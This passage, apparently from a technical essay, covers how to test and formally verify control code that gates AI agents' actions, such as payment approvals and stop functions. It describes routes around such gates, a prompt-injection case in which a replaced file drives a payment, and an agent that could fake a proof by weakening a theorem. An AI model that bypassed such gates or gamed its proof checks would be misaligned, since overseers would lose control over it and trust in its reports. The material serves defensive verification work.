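- at the end of a run with a failure, a fixed bonus;
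- at the end of a run without one, a penalty equal to the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to failing.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely failing sequence gets the highest score. For the payment gate, the program would choose the commands. With fifty equally likely commands, each one in the sequence would lower the score by ln 50, or about 3.9 points, so the program would search for the shortest violation. If the probabilities came from recorded agent traffic, it would search for the violation those agents are most likely to cause.

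Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of collisions. The learning program controlled how the pilots flew when no warning was active. It searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 iterations for each, and in 18 it brought the aircraft within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. In one case, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds between a warning and the pilot's response, so the aircraft that the system had told to climb started its climb from below the other.

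In almost six million randomly simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision in about one in 5,700. The 18% is consistent with this rate because it is the share of starting situations from which the search found some way to cause a near-collision, however improbable.

The search depends heavily on miss distance. Without it, the tester can give every run without a failure the same large penalty, but then the program can't rank two clean runs by how close they came to failing. For fault B, the program would have to produce the three commands by chance before it had any information about them.

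A search that finds one violation may miss others. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), falsification methods often converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the worst one. A tester should therefore fix each fault and search again.

### Recovering a probability from biased samples

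A search that produces many failures doesn't directly show how common they are in real use. Importance sampling corrects for this. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in real use and q(x) its probability in the test. The tester draws N inputs from q and computes

estimated failure probability = (1/N) × Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where the sum covers only the inputs that fail. Each failure counts for less if the test made it more likely.

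Suppose real requests have amounts spread evenly from 0 to 65,535, and the test draws 65,535 one time in twenty. Each failure then has a weight of (1/65,536)/(1/20), or about 0.0003. If the agent pays every amount drawn in 1,000 tests, about 50 tests draw 65,535 and fail, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.0003/1,000, or about 1 in 65,536. The typical error is about 14%. Plain random sampling would need about 3.4 million tests to be equally precise.

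The method fails if the test can never draw some of the inputs that cause failures in use. For example, if the test draws only amounts from 1 to 400, it estimates the probability of fault A as zero, however long it runs. The formula requires q(x) to be positive wherever p(x) is positive and the system fails.

A subtler problem arises when the test draws some failures too rarely. Suppose a system has two kinds of failure:

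| | Probability in real use | Probability in the test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.0001 |
| Second kind | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 |

The estimate is correct when averaged over many test runs. But in 99% of runs with 10,000 inputs, the second kind of failure never appears, and the estimate is about 1 in 100,000, eleven times too low. If one such failure appears, the estimate rises to 1%, about 90 times too high.

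Corso and colleagues say that large weights are a sign of a badly chosen q. In this example, the sign is missing from exactly the 99% of runs that underestimate the risk, because those runs never draw the input with the large weight. Drawing half of the inputs from real use, the remedy that limited M earlier, also keeps every weight at or below 2. But it requires p, and nobody knows p for an attacker who deliberately picks inputs.

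The ideal sampling distribution q would draw only failing inputs, in proportion to their probability in use, and a single test would give the exact failure probability. Constructing it requires knowing that probability in advance, so practical methods approximate the ideal q.

### Rare failures of trained agents

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), an early study of learned agents, shows how much testing a search can save. The researchers tested agents that drove a simulated car and agents that kept a simulated humanoid standing. Each test started from a random track or posture. They trained a second program to predict which starts would lead to failure, using records from earlier in each agent's training, when the agent failed more often. The search then repeatedly drew a batch of random starts and tested only the one with the highest predicted risk.

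| Median over five agents | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random tests until the first failure | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Tests chosen by the search | 5 | 33 |
| Random tests to estimate the failure rate within a factor of three | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Tests with importance sampling | 750 | 15,000 |

The last two rows use 95% reliability rather than medians. Training the humanoid agent took fewer than 300,000 runs, and even 300,000 random tests would have missed every failure about 6% of the time. The saving was much smaller for estimating the failure rate than for finding one failure, because an estimate has to cover all kinds of failure. The method also assumes that the final agent fails in similar ways to its weaker predecessors, and a payment gate may have no such predecessors.

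Since 2025, researchers have applied similar ideas to language models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked models 313 harmful questions. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers per question, 74.0% of the questions received at least one harmful answer. To estimate such probabilities with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, they altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then reweighted the results.

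In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) went further by adjusting the model's weights. For one family of events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the adjustment itself. The estimates were still rough. When each estimate used 128 samples from the small model GPT-2, 95% of the estimates for a typical event fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

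They also explain why a yes-or-no event provides no guidance for the search until it happens. A score for partial success would have to rank answers in which the event doesn't occur, and the ideal score, the probability that the event will still happen, is as hard to compute as the original probability. Their method therefore uses a separate, approximate signal.

Multilevel splitting avoids the problem when a good score exists. The tester sets intermediate levels and restarts from the runs that got furthest. If one run in ten at each stage reaches the next level, nine levels are enough to reach an event with a probability of 1 in a billion. For the spending limit, the levels could be totals of 500, 800 and 950. That score has no intermediate levels for Fault A. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a related approach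 that repeatedly shifts effort to unfinished answers that seem more likely to reach the event.

Importance sampling returns an estimate of zero when no search finds the event. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that this often happened to methods that search for triggering inputs when the target was extremely rare, even though every target had a probability of at least 1 in a billion.

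Another option is to extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer, and how the highest of these probabilities grew with the number of queries. From 900 queries, they forecast the highest probability among 90,000. In tests of misuse, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. But *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that such forecasts tend to be too low if real use contains a rare kind of input missing from the test set.

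For control code, these methods can help estimate the deployment distribution. A tester who suspects fault A could use them to estimate how often a particular agent requests a payment of 65,535, but they don't identify which request to look for.

### AI models that read the code

A person looking for faults in the gate would probably start by reading it, and AI models can now do the same. In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, described how Anthropic used one of its models to look for unknown security faults:

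1. The model ranks every file of a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting fault.
2. Separate copies of the model each start on a different file, beginning with the highest ranks. Each works in an isolated environment with the source code and the running program.
3. Each copy reads the code, forms a hypothesis about a possible fault, and runs the program to confirm or reject it. It repeats this as often as necessary.
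4. It reports either that it found no fault, or a fault with steps to reproduce it.
5. Another copy checks whether the reported fault is real and important.

One search found a 27-year-old fault in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The faulty code tracks missing pieces of data sent over a network. It stores the gaps in a list, deletes a gap when the other computer confirms receiving that piece, and adds a new one when a later piece is missing. If one confirmation both deleted the only gap and added another, the code tried to attach the new gap to an entry that no longer existed, and the machine crashed.

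This could happen because a missing check allowed the confirmed range to start about 2³¹ away from the normal range. The code compared positions by subtracting 32-bit numbers, and at that distance the subtraction overflowed. The range then passed two comparisons that looked impossible to satisfy together, one for starting before the gap and one for starting after everything confirmed so far.

To find this fault, a searcher has to notice that two conditions that seem contradictory can both hold. A searcher can notice this by reading the code, without needing a score that improves as the search gets closer to the fault. The model also found a fault in the video library FFmpeg that, like fault A, involves the special value 65,535.

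A reader of the payment gate's code could notice the comparison with 65,535, the wrong table entry behind fault B, and the gap between check and send in fault C. To find fault D, the reader would also need the code or configuration of the second payment tool. The reader's hypotheses still need testing. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because a standard tool reliably confirms them. For the gate, the invariant checks in the stateful test could confirm suspected faults, as long as the test can reproduce the suspected input and timing.

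The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 in total, and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old fault. The run that found the fault cost less than $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. If only one run in a thousand finds such a fault, a tester who pays for 100 runs misses it about 90% of the time.

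By May, independent security firms and, in a few cases, Anthropic had checked 1,752 of the faults that the model rated as serious in open-source projects. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), 90.6% were real, and 62.4% were both real and serious. These figures measure how accurate the model's reports were, but not how many faults it missed.

### What a failed search shows

As with fuzzing, the 3/N bound doesn't apply when an adversarial search finds no violation. Lee and colleagues found no near-collision in 82 encounters, and they say it is uncertain whether none was possible or the search missed one.

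How much a failed search should reassure a tester depends on its power s, the probability that it would have found a violation if one existed. If the tester initially believes with probability π that the gate has a violation, the probability after a failed search is

π(1 − s) / (1 − πs)

If the probability that a violation exists starts at 50%, a failed search with a power of 90% lowers it to 9%, but one with a power of 20% lowers it only to 44%. Unlike the 3/N bound, this result is about whether any violation exists, and a safety invariant requires that none does. But the result is useless if nobody knows the search's power, s.

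A larger budget usually makes a search more likely to find a fault, but some searches can't find certain faults at any budget. Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying the starting conditions that had made an agent fail during training. This search found no failures in one humanoid agent, which had learned to handle all of those conditions but still failed from others. Replaying old failures against a repaired payment gate can likewise miss faults that those failures didn't expose.

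A search's power to find violations also depends on the searcher's skill. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 when it tried Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6. The browser versions differed, and the effort may have too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model. But many of the faults probably existed when the weaker model searched. Stronger models have come out since, and attackers can also use them. An old search that found nothing is therefore weaker evidence about what attackers can find now, even if the gate's code hasn't changed.

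Defenders of adversarial search can reply that its power, the chance of finding a fault that exists, is measurable. A tester can plant known faults in copies of the gate, hide their locations from the searcher, and count how many the search finds. If it finds all of 20 planted faults, its power for faults of that kind is at least 86% with 95% confidence. Finding nothing in the real gate would then lower an initial 50% probability that the gate has such a fault to about 12% or less.

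This reply is sound if the real faults resemble the planted ones, but an average over different kinds of fault can be badly misleading. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested their tool on 21 rules, including the car's speed limit. All 21 can be violated, since for each one some existing tool finds a violation every time. With GPT-5-mini and up to 100 simulations per run, their tool found a violation in 74% of runs. If that rate applied to every rule, ten independent runs on the same rule would all fail only about once in 800,000. But all ten failed on four of the 21 rules. For one of these, a rule about the car's gear, the best conventional tool needed only 2.4 simulations on average to find a violation.

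A tester should therefore measure power separately for each kind of fault, such as special values, command sequences, timing and routes around the gate. Using several different searchers also helps, because one may find faults that another can't. The tester can run each new model on the same planted faults, and if it finds some that the old one missed, the tester should search the real gate again.

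## Model checking and formal proof

When a random test or an adversarial search finds nothing, a violation may still exist. If the system is small enough, a tester can determine whether one does by trying every case.

### Trying every short sequence

A tester can run every sequence of three commands if the gate is reduced to two requests, each for an amount of 300, and the halt is left out. Five operations on two requests make ten commands, so there are 10³ = 1,000 sequences. The tester runs each one on a fresh gate and checks the invariants after every step. Fault B depends only on three consecutive commands, so two of the 1,000 sequences expose it, one for each request. At 10,000 sequences a second, the check takes a tenth of a second and finds the fault every time. Random testing with sequences of 20 commands over ten requests needed about 2,100 runs to find it with 95% probability.

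Enumeration works well here because fault B takes few commands and few different requests to trigger. None of the 1,000 sequences would trigger a fault that needs a fourth command or three different requests. Longer sequences quickly become too numerous to check. The 10¹⁰ sequences of ten commands would take about 12 days, and the 10²⁰ sequences of twenty would take some 300 million years.

A model checker avoids most of this work because many sequences lead to the same state. It proceeds as follows:

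1. Put the initial state on a list.
2. Take a state from the list and apply every command to it.
3. Check the invariants in each resulting state. If one fails, return the commands that led there.
4. Add any state not seen before to the list, and return to step 2 until the list is empty.

Suppose each of the two requests is new, waiting, approved, cancelled or paid. That makes 25 combinations, and the halt flag doubles them to 50. To represent fault B, the model's state must also include the last two commands, which raises the number of states to at most 6,650. Trying all 11 commands from each state takes about 73,000 steps and covers sequences of every length.

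Amounts are harder to handle. If each of the two requests can have any amount from 0 to 65,535, there are over 4 billion initial states. Testers usually include only a few amounts in the model, such as 300, 1,000 and 1,001, but a model limited to these can't contain fault A. A proof can cover all amounts at once.

### Proving the gate's invariants by induction

For the proof, let P be the total paid so far and a the amount of the request that a command names. The model also records, separately from the request's status, whether a person's consent to it still stands. A proof by induction shows that the invariants hold in the initial state, and that if they hold in some state, they still hold after any command. They therefore hold after any number of commands.

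A direct proof attempt fails at invariant 3. Suppose the gate has made no wrong payment, but a request still has the status "approved" after someone has withdrawn consent for it. All three invariants hold in this state, yet the next release breaks invariant 3. A correct gate never reaches this state, but the proof has to show that. The usual remedy is to prove a stronger statement, here by adding a fourth condition that every request with the status "approved" still has consent.

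At the start, the gate has paid nothing and no request is approved, so all four conditions hold. The remaining cases are the six commands:

| Command | What it does in the model | Why the four conditions still hold |
|---|---|---|
| submit | Changes a new request to "waiting" | No payment, and the request isn't approved |
| approve | Changes "waiting" to "approved" and records consent | No payment, and the approved request has consent |
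| cancel | Changes "approved" to "cancelled" and withdraws consent | No payment, and the request is no longer approved |
| resubmit | Changes "cancelled" to "waiting" | No payment, and the request isn't approved |
| release | Pays if the request is approved, the halt flag is off and P + a ≤ 1,000 | The new total is P + a, no halt has happened, and the fourth condition guarantees consent |
| halt | Sets the halt flag | No payment |

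A command that doesn't fit the request's status changes nothing. These six cases cover every amount, any number of requests, and sequences of any length.

Fault A breaks the release case. The gate now pays if a = 65,535 or P + a ≤ 1,000, and the proof must show that the new total is at most 1,000 either way. For a = 65,535, this requires P + 65,535 ≤ 1,000, which is false. A proof tool stops at this case, so the tester sees the special value without searching for it.

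Fault B breaks the resubmit case. If the last two commands approved and cancelled the same request, the faulty table entry marks it "approved" although its consent is no longer valid, so the fourth condition fails and the gate pays.

Either fault makes the proof fail only if the model contains it. If someone writes the model from the specification, resubmit will lead to "waiting" in the model, and the proof will succeed even though the real table has the wrong entry. The model's arithmetic can also differ from the code's. If the code adds 16-bit numbers, 900 + 65,000 wraps around to 364, and the gate pays the 65,000. The proof about ordinary whole numbers remains valid, but it doesn't apply to that code.

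Whether fault C appears depends on how finely the model divides the release. In the table, checking the flag and paying are a single step, so no halt can come between them and the proof succeeds. If the model instead splits the release into a check that marks the request "cleared" and a send that pays any cleared request, the proof fails in the send case, because nothing guarantees that the halt flag is off. Adding the condition that no request is in the cleared state while the gate is halted doesn't fix the proof, because a halt between the check and the send breaks that condition. A model checker would return the sequence submit, approve, check, halt, send. If halt and release share a lock, a halt has to wait until the cleared request has been sent, and the proof of invariant 2 succeeds again.

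Fault D never appears because none of the six commands uses the second payment tool. The proof would fail at once if an author added a seventh command, "pay directly", but only an author who already knew about the second payment route would add it.

### SoundGate

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) applied nearly all of these methods to SoundGate, control code released in July 2026 that runs outside the agent's framework. A tool submits each effect, such as an email or a payment, to SoundGate and may go ahead only when SoundGate returns a release. Khan built it after finding that the stop functions of widely used agent frameworks did not always work.

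Every effect carries its run number and an idempotency key that stays the same across retries. SoundGate refuses an effect if someone has cancelled its run or rejected the effect, or if SoundGate has already released the same effect. Of the remaining effects, it holds those that need approval and releases the others.

| Method | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences with invariant checks | The Rust code | Found a double release |
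| TLC, a model checker | A model with up to four runs of three keys each | Found a contradictory record; no violation in 74,805,201 states after the fixes |
| TLAPS, a proof system | The same model with any number of runs and keys | Checked all 68 proof obligations |
| Verus, a proof tool for Rust | A model that follows the Rust code line by line, without concurrency | Proved all 11 items |
| Loom, a concurrency checker | The Rust code with two threads, in every order | No failure in three test programs |
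| Random comparison | Model and Rust code on 12 million operations | No difference |
| Exhaustive comparison | Model and Rust code from all 729 states of a small version | No difference in 14,580 steps |

The double release took only a few operations. An agent submitted an effect that required approval, and SoundGate held it. If the agent resubmitted the effect with the approval requirement switched off, SoundGate released it but left the old entry waiting. Approving that entry later released the effect a second time, which in a payment system would have charged the customer twice.

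The model checker then found a defect that the random tests had missed. If a rejection arrived after SoundGate had released an effect, the effect ended up on both the released and the rejected lists. Verus stopped at the same step.

Exhaustive search quickly reaches its limit as runs and keys are added. Two runs with two keys each have 729 states, three runs with three keys have 804,357, and four runs with three keys have 74,805,201. These numbers are 27², 93³ and 93⁴, as expected if the runs don't affect one another. The largest search took 29 minutes on 16 threads. A fifth run would multiply the states by 93, to about 7 billion, and the search would take almost two days at the same speed. Even a complete search can miss a state, because TLC identifies states by short numerical fingerprints and can skip one that shares its fingerprint with another. For the largest search, TLC estimated a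 0.18% chance that two states had shared a fingerprint.

The induction proof removes the limit on runs and keys. As with the payment gate, the four safety rules alone weren't enough for the proof, so Khan proved a stronger invariant. It includes the condition that SoundGate keeps no separate records for the effects of a closed run. Without this condition, the proof would fail for the operation that closes a run.

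The proof is about a model, and only testing connects that model to the Rust code. Khan applies the 3/N rule to 12 million test operations and concludes that the model and the code differ on at most one operation in 4 million under the test's distribution. But those operations came from only 200,000 independent sequences, which gives a weaker bound of about one in 67,000 per sequence. The exhaustive comparison is stronger evidence for the small version, since it tried all 20 possible operations from each of the 729 states. An attempt to check the Rust code directly with another tool, Kani, got stuck in the standard library's data structures before it reached SoundGate's own logic.

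To test whether the comparison could detect errors, Khan planted five faults in the Rust code. The exhaustive comparison caught four. Loom caught the fifth, which has an effect only when a decision and a cancellation arrive at the same time.

All of this assumes complete mediation. Khan enforces part of it through the operating system, which blocks every network destination except SoundGate. If a developer forgets to connect a tool to SoundGate, the tool fails with a network error instead of acting unchecked. For the payment gate, such a rule would cut off the second payment tool and so remove fault D. A tool could still act through shared files, local connections or shared memory. When Khan also restricted these, an unconnected test tool's attempts to use all three failed.

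### Proofs about what agents may do with data

Tether, the policy engine that Sistla and colleagues wrote in Lean, comes with two kinds of proof. Some apply to every policy. For example, a refused action leaves the security labels unchanged, and if one policy requires another, no rule added later can override the required policy's refusals. Others apply to a single 24-rule policy, for which Sistla and colleagues proved seven invariants, including that secret data never enters the agent's context. These invariants hold for sequences of any length, again by induction. An AI model writes either a proof or a sequence that breaks the invariant, and Lean checks the result.

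The proofs start from actions such as "copy this file" or "upload this file", but a real agent runs shell commands. Tether therefore executes each command in a sandbox, records its calls to the operating system and infers the actions from them. If Tether overlooks a copy of the confidential inventory, the copy keeps its public label and the proved policy allows the upload. Nobody has proved this inference correct, and Sistla and colleagues test it by fuzzing instead. A generator draws a sequence of file operations and carries out each one in a randomly chosen way, such as a chain of shell commands or a direct transfer inside the kernel. The test compares Tether's labels and decision with those the intended operations should produce. Fuzzing and deliberate attempts to bypass Tether exposed gaps in the tracing, such as in its handling of hard links, which give one file a second name.

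Because Tether monitors one run at a time, it can't fully guarantee noninterference, the rule that secrets must not influence public output. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) prove a form of this rule for the LLMbda calculus, a programming language in which prompting an AI model is a basic operation. Every value carries a label for secrecy and trust, and every operation passes the labels on. The theorem covers every program in the language, including code the model writes while the agent is running.

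An AI model's answers are random, so the theorem compares probabilities. It also allows secrets to influence whether a program finishes. Suppose two inputs differ only in their secrets, and the program fails to finish in 2% of runs with one and 4% with the other. Half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all visible results is then at most 3 percentage points, the average of the two failure rates. To prove this, Garby and colleagues define a second way of running programs that skips a computation as soon as it depends on a secret. Each visible result then has the same probability for both inputs, and this probability is an upper limit on how often the real program produces that result, whatever the secrets are.

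Garby and colleagues also proved that their interpreter, the program that runs the agent, matches the language's definition. What remains is a list of assumptions:

- The AI model's answers follow the probability distribution in the theorem.
- The unproved code that contacts the AI model over the network works correctly.
- All data sources are part of the program, which isn't true of an agent that uses real external services.
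- Developers label the sources correctly.

The language also has an "endorse" operation, which relabels untrusted data as trusted. The proof shows that endorsing data can't leak secrets, but endorsing can let an attacker's data influence an action. In tests with a simulated bank, the attack succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, both on a task that told the agent to make a payment according to a file. The attacker had replaced the file, and the agent's plan endorsed its contents, so neither payment violated the theorem.

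*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the payment gate because it deals with approvals and the order of events. It checks each tool call against rules such as "the customer has confirmed this exact exchange". The paper defines what the rules mean separately from the program that evaluates them, then proves that, for every history of events, the program allows a call exactly when the rules do. On a customer-service benchmark, agents without the guard executed at least 33 forbidden calls, and agents with it executed none.

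This proof assumes that the consent records are correct. In the experiments, another AI model simulated the confirmation screen, and it sometimes produced incorrect records. The payment gate has the same gap, since a proof of invariant 3 shows that the gate requires a recorded approval, but not that a person gave it. Sankar and colleagues also note that they drafted the formal rules with the help of an AI model and corrected them by hand, and that the proofs can't detect mistakes or omissions in those rules.

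### Bugs outside the proved code

Tests of verified software show where such assumptions fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 experiment on lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents had written and proved in Lean. One of its main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original. The experimenter removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then had an AI agent attack what was left. Sixteen fuzzers made 105,823,818 runs in about 19 hours.

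They found no memory errors in the verified code but found two faults outside it. One was in the unverified code that reads ZIP archives. This code takes the size of the compressed data from the file without checking it, so a 156-byte file that gives this size as several exabytes makes the program run out of memory.

The other fault was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23, just as 900 + 65,000 wrapped around to 364. The program then tries to read an enormous amount of data into 23 bytes and can overwrite other memory. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 until then, so a payment gate written in Lean could have contained it even if someone had carefully proved the gate's invariants.

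Compiled code can also behave differently from the definition used in a proof. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* reported such a case in a Lean function that extracts part of a text. For a one-byte extract starting at an extremely large position, the logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled function returned the whole original. Trail of Bits used both results in one proof to conclude that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Any statement can be proved from such a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

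The false proof relied on "native_decide", a command that accepts the result of compiled code as true, and not on an error in the kernel, the small part of Lean that checks proofs. Reviewers can catch such proofs because Lean can list a proof's assumptions, including this one. The build of Sankar and colleagues, for example, automatically rejects any theorem that depends on a nonstandard assumption or on "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. These checks don't protect the running program. If a gate had used the faulty function to read a payee's name, a sound proof about the logical definition would not have described what the compiled gate did. The Lean developers fixed the memory problem in about three hours and the remaining mismatch within five days.

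Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for such failures more systematically. They spent over eight months examining three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers, and found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | It allowed a server to carry out a repeated request twice |
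| Verification tools | 3 | An interrupted tool accepted incorrect programs |
| Code between the proved part and the operating system | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in two pieces |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |

The last row is strong evidence for the proofs, because these protocols are hard to get right and the researchers specifically looked for protocol bugs. The other bugs mostly came from wrong assumptions about the network, the disk or the operating system. One system assumed that the network never delivers a message twice, but it used a type of connection that can. The same mistake in the payment gate would be to assume that the provider never receives a payment request twice.

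Most of the faulty code was only a few hundred lines long, which makes it a good target for tests. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that automatically detects 13 of the 16. They designed it after finding the bugs, so its success rate on unknown bugs is probably lower.

### How Cedar divides the work between proofs and random tests

Amazon's authorisation language, Cedar, combines the two methods. Applications send Cedar requests to check whether a user may perform an action, and Cedar decides according to written policies. According to *How We Built Cedar*, the developers wrote a 1,673-line model of Cedar in Lean and proved properties such as "if any rule forbids a request, Cedar refuses it". The proofs take up another 5,714 lines. Applications use a separate version in Rust, roughly ten times as long as the model. Every day, random tests send millions of policies and requests to both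 and compare the answers.

The developers could have compiled the Lean model and used it directly, but few programmers know Lean and it lacks many common libraries. They judged that tools for proving Rust code correct didn't yet support enough of the language.

Writing the proofs exposed four bugs, all in the validator, which checks policies for type errors before anyone uses them. One of them could make the validator run forever, which tests would have had difficulty detecting. Random testing found 21 more:

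| What the random test checked | Bugs |
|---|---|
| The Rust and Lean versions make the same authorisation decision | 6 |
| The Rust and Lean validators agree | 4 |
| Printing a policy and reading it back returns the same policy | 6 |
| The same, with automatic formatting in between | 2 |
| A policy that passes validation never causes a type error | 3 |

These counts don't show that testing is five times as effective as proof, because the proofs covered a short, deliberately simple model and the tests covered the long production code. Tests of policy parsing, printing and formatting found eight of the 21 bugs, and the parser has no Lean model. Comparing the production code with the model also revealed a bug in a third-party package for IP addresses, and the developers replaced the package.

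If a generator drew policies and requests independently, most policies would refer to things that don't exist. Cedar's main generator therefore first draws a description of the permitted data types and then data, policies and requests that fit it. The developers hoped that coverage feedback would lead a looser generator to such inputs, but it didn't, so they use both generators. Changes cited in *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* show that they were still adjusting the generators in 2026, for example to make the generated hierarchies smaller.

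A payment gate could use the same arrangement. The six-case proof would cover the rules, and random tests would compare the model with the running code. Those tests would reveal fault A only if they drew the value 65,535.

### The cost of writing proofs

For decades, the main argument against formal proof was the work it takes. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) note in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* that one difficult step in a proof about concurrent programs can take an expert hours or days. Earlier AI systems proved roughly 12% to 48% of the theorems in their tests, most of which concerned simpler programs without concurrency.

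Kan and colleagues used a general coding agent, Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 4.7, to prove lemmas (intermediate theorems). The proof assistant Coq checked each proof and returned any errors, and the agent could try up to thirty times per lemma. Without help from an expert, it proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a framework for proofs about concurrent programs, and all 217 in a set about Rust's standard libraries. It also proved all 318 theorems of a library, of which earlier AI systems had proved about one in eight.

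People had already published proofs of these lemmas, and the model may have seen some of them in training. This matters less for 72 lemmas from an unfinished Lean version of Iris, which nobody had yet translated from Coq, and the agent proved all of those too. Lean-zip is further evidence, because AI agents wrote both the program and its proofs. According to Trail of Bits, Anthropic has also published a far larger proof, of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines of Lean.

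The effort of writing a proof is therefore no longer a good reason to skip it for a small payment gate, and an agent can repair the proof after each change to the code. The proof assistant checks the steps, but people still have to read the theorem, the model and the list of assumptions, because an agent could "prove" invariant 1 by raising the limit in its statement to 100,000. Kan and colleagues guard against this by automatically rejecting any attempt that drops or changes a lemma, leaves a proof unfinished, or adds the desired result as an assumption.

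## Coverage measures and the evidence that would justify confidence

Even with a proof of its rules, the payment gate needs tests that compare the model with the running code, and someone has to judge when those tests are thorough enough. People usually base that judgment on coverage measures. Each is the share of things a test could exercise, such as lines of code or orders of commands, that the tests did exercise.

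### What the measures count

Suppose the gate decides every release in a single line of code, which contains fault A:

```
if approved and not halted and (amount = 65,535 or total + amount <= 1,000): pay
```

Fault B is still one wrong entry in the table that gives a request's new status. The next table shows what each measure counts and whether a full score would guarantee that the tests expose either fault.

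| Measure | What it counts | Fault A | Fault B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line coverage | Lines that ran at least once | No | No |
| Branch coverage | Outcomes, true or false, that each decision has had | No | No |
| Condition coverage in aviation | Conditions that changed a decision on their own | Yes | No |
| Transition coverage | Pairs of state and command that occurred | No | Only if the state includes the last two commands |
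| t-way coverage | Combinations of t chosen input values that occurred | Only if 65,535 is a chosen value | Only if the inputs are three consecutive commands |
| Input categories | Tests in each category the tester named | Only if a category requires it | Only if a category requires it |
| Mutation score | Mutants that made a test fail | If some mutant repairs it | If some mutant repairs it |

None of these coverage measures ensures that the tests expose fault C or D, because no list of the gate's lines, values or commands includes the timing of a halt or a second payment tool.

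One payment of 300 gives full line coverage of the code above, and one refusal completes its branch coverage. Low scores are more informative than high ones. The developers' tests that Xiong and colleagues examined ran 44% of the harness code on average, so they provided no evidence about the other 56%. But even a low score can be ambiguous, since some code can't run on any input. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) points out that a precise and efficient way to identify such code would solve software verification. Coverage also can't detect missing code, so a gate with no halt check can still score 100%.

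Aviation uses a stricter measure called modified condition/decision coverage, which the standard DO-178C requires for software whose failure could be catastrophic. For each condition in a decision, the tests must show that changing this condition alone changes the outcome. For the gate, with nothing paid so far, five tests are enough:

| Approved | Halted | Amount | Gate's response | What the test shows |
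|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 300 | pays | Starting point |
| no | no | 300 | refuses | Approval matters |
| yes | yes | 300 | refuses | The halt matters |
| yes | no | 2,000 | refuses | The limit matters |
| yes | no | 65,535 | pays | The special value matters |

The last test breaks invariant 1. Nobody had to suspect that 65,535 was special, because the measure requires a test for every condition in the code. If the special value were in a library or a table, the measure would not require this test.

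Transition coverage depends on what the tester counts as a state. The small model with two requests has 50 states and 11 commands, which makes 550 transitions. Tests could cover all of them without exposing fault B if the approval, cancellation and resubmission never ran one right after another. Only about one in fifty of the random lists that contain those three commands in the right order runs them that way. If the state also includes the last two commands, there are about 73,000 transitions, and covering them all triggers the fault.

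t-way coverage can be high even when the tests never do anything useful. Take three yes-or-no facts about a release: whether the request has approval, whether a halt is in force, and whether the amount exceeds the limit. These four tests contain every combination of any two facts:

| Approved | Halted | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | no |
| no | yes | yes |
| yes | no | yes |
| yes | yes | no |

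The four releases achieve 100% 2-way coverage, but the gate should refuse all of them. They cover only half of the 3-way combinations, and the missing half includes the only combination in which the gate should pay.

### Checking that a category is frequent enough

A tester can also name the situations that matter, such as releases that only a halt should stop, and count the tests in which they occur. QuickCheck can label tests this way and check statistically whether a label occurs often enough.

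Suppose the tester wants this category to make up 5% of tests, and would change the generator if the share were only 1%. Watching the percentage and stopping when it looks right would be misleading, because a random percentage sometimes looks right by luck. A sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allows for this. The tester keeps a score that starts at zero:

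- a test in the category adds ln(0.05/0.01), or 1.61;
- any other test adds ln(0.95/0.99), or −0.041;
- at +4.6 the tester accepts that the share is 5%, and at −4.6 that it is 1%.

Each of the two possible mistakes then has a probability of about 1%. If the category never occurs, the score reaches −4.6 after 112 tests. If the true share is 5%, the decision takes about 110 tests on average.

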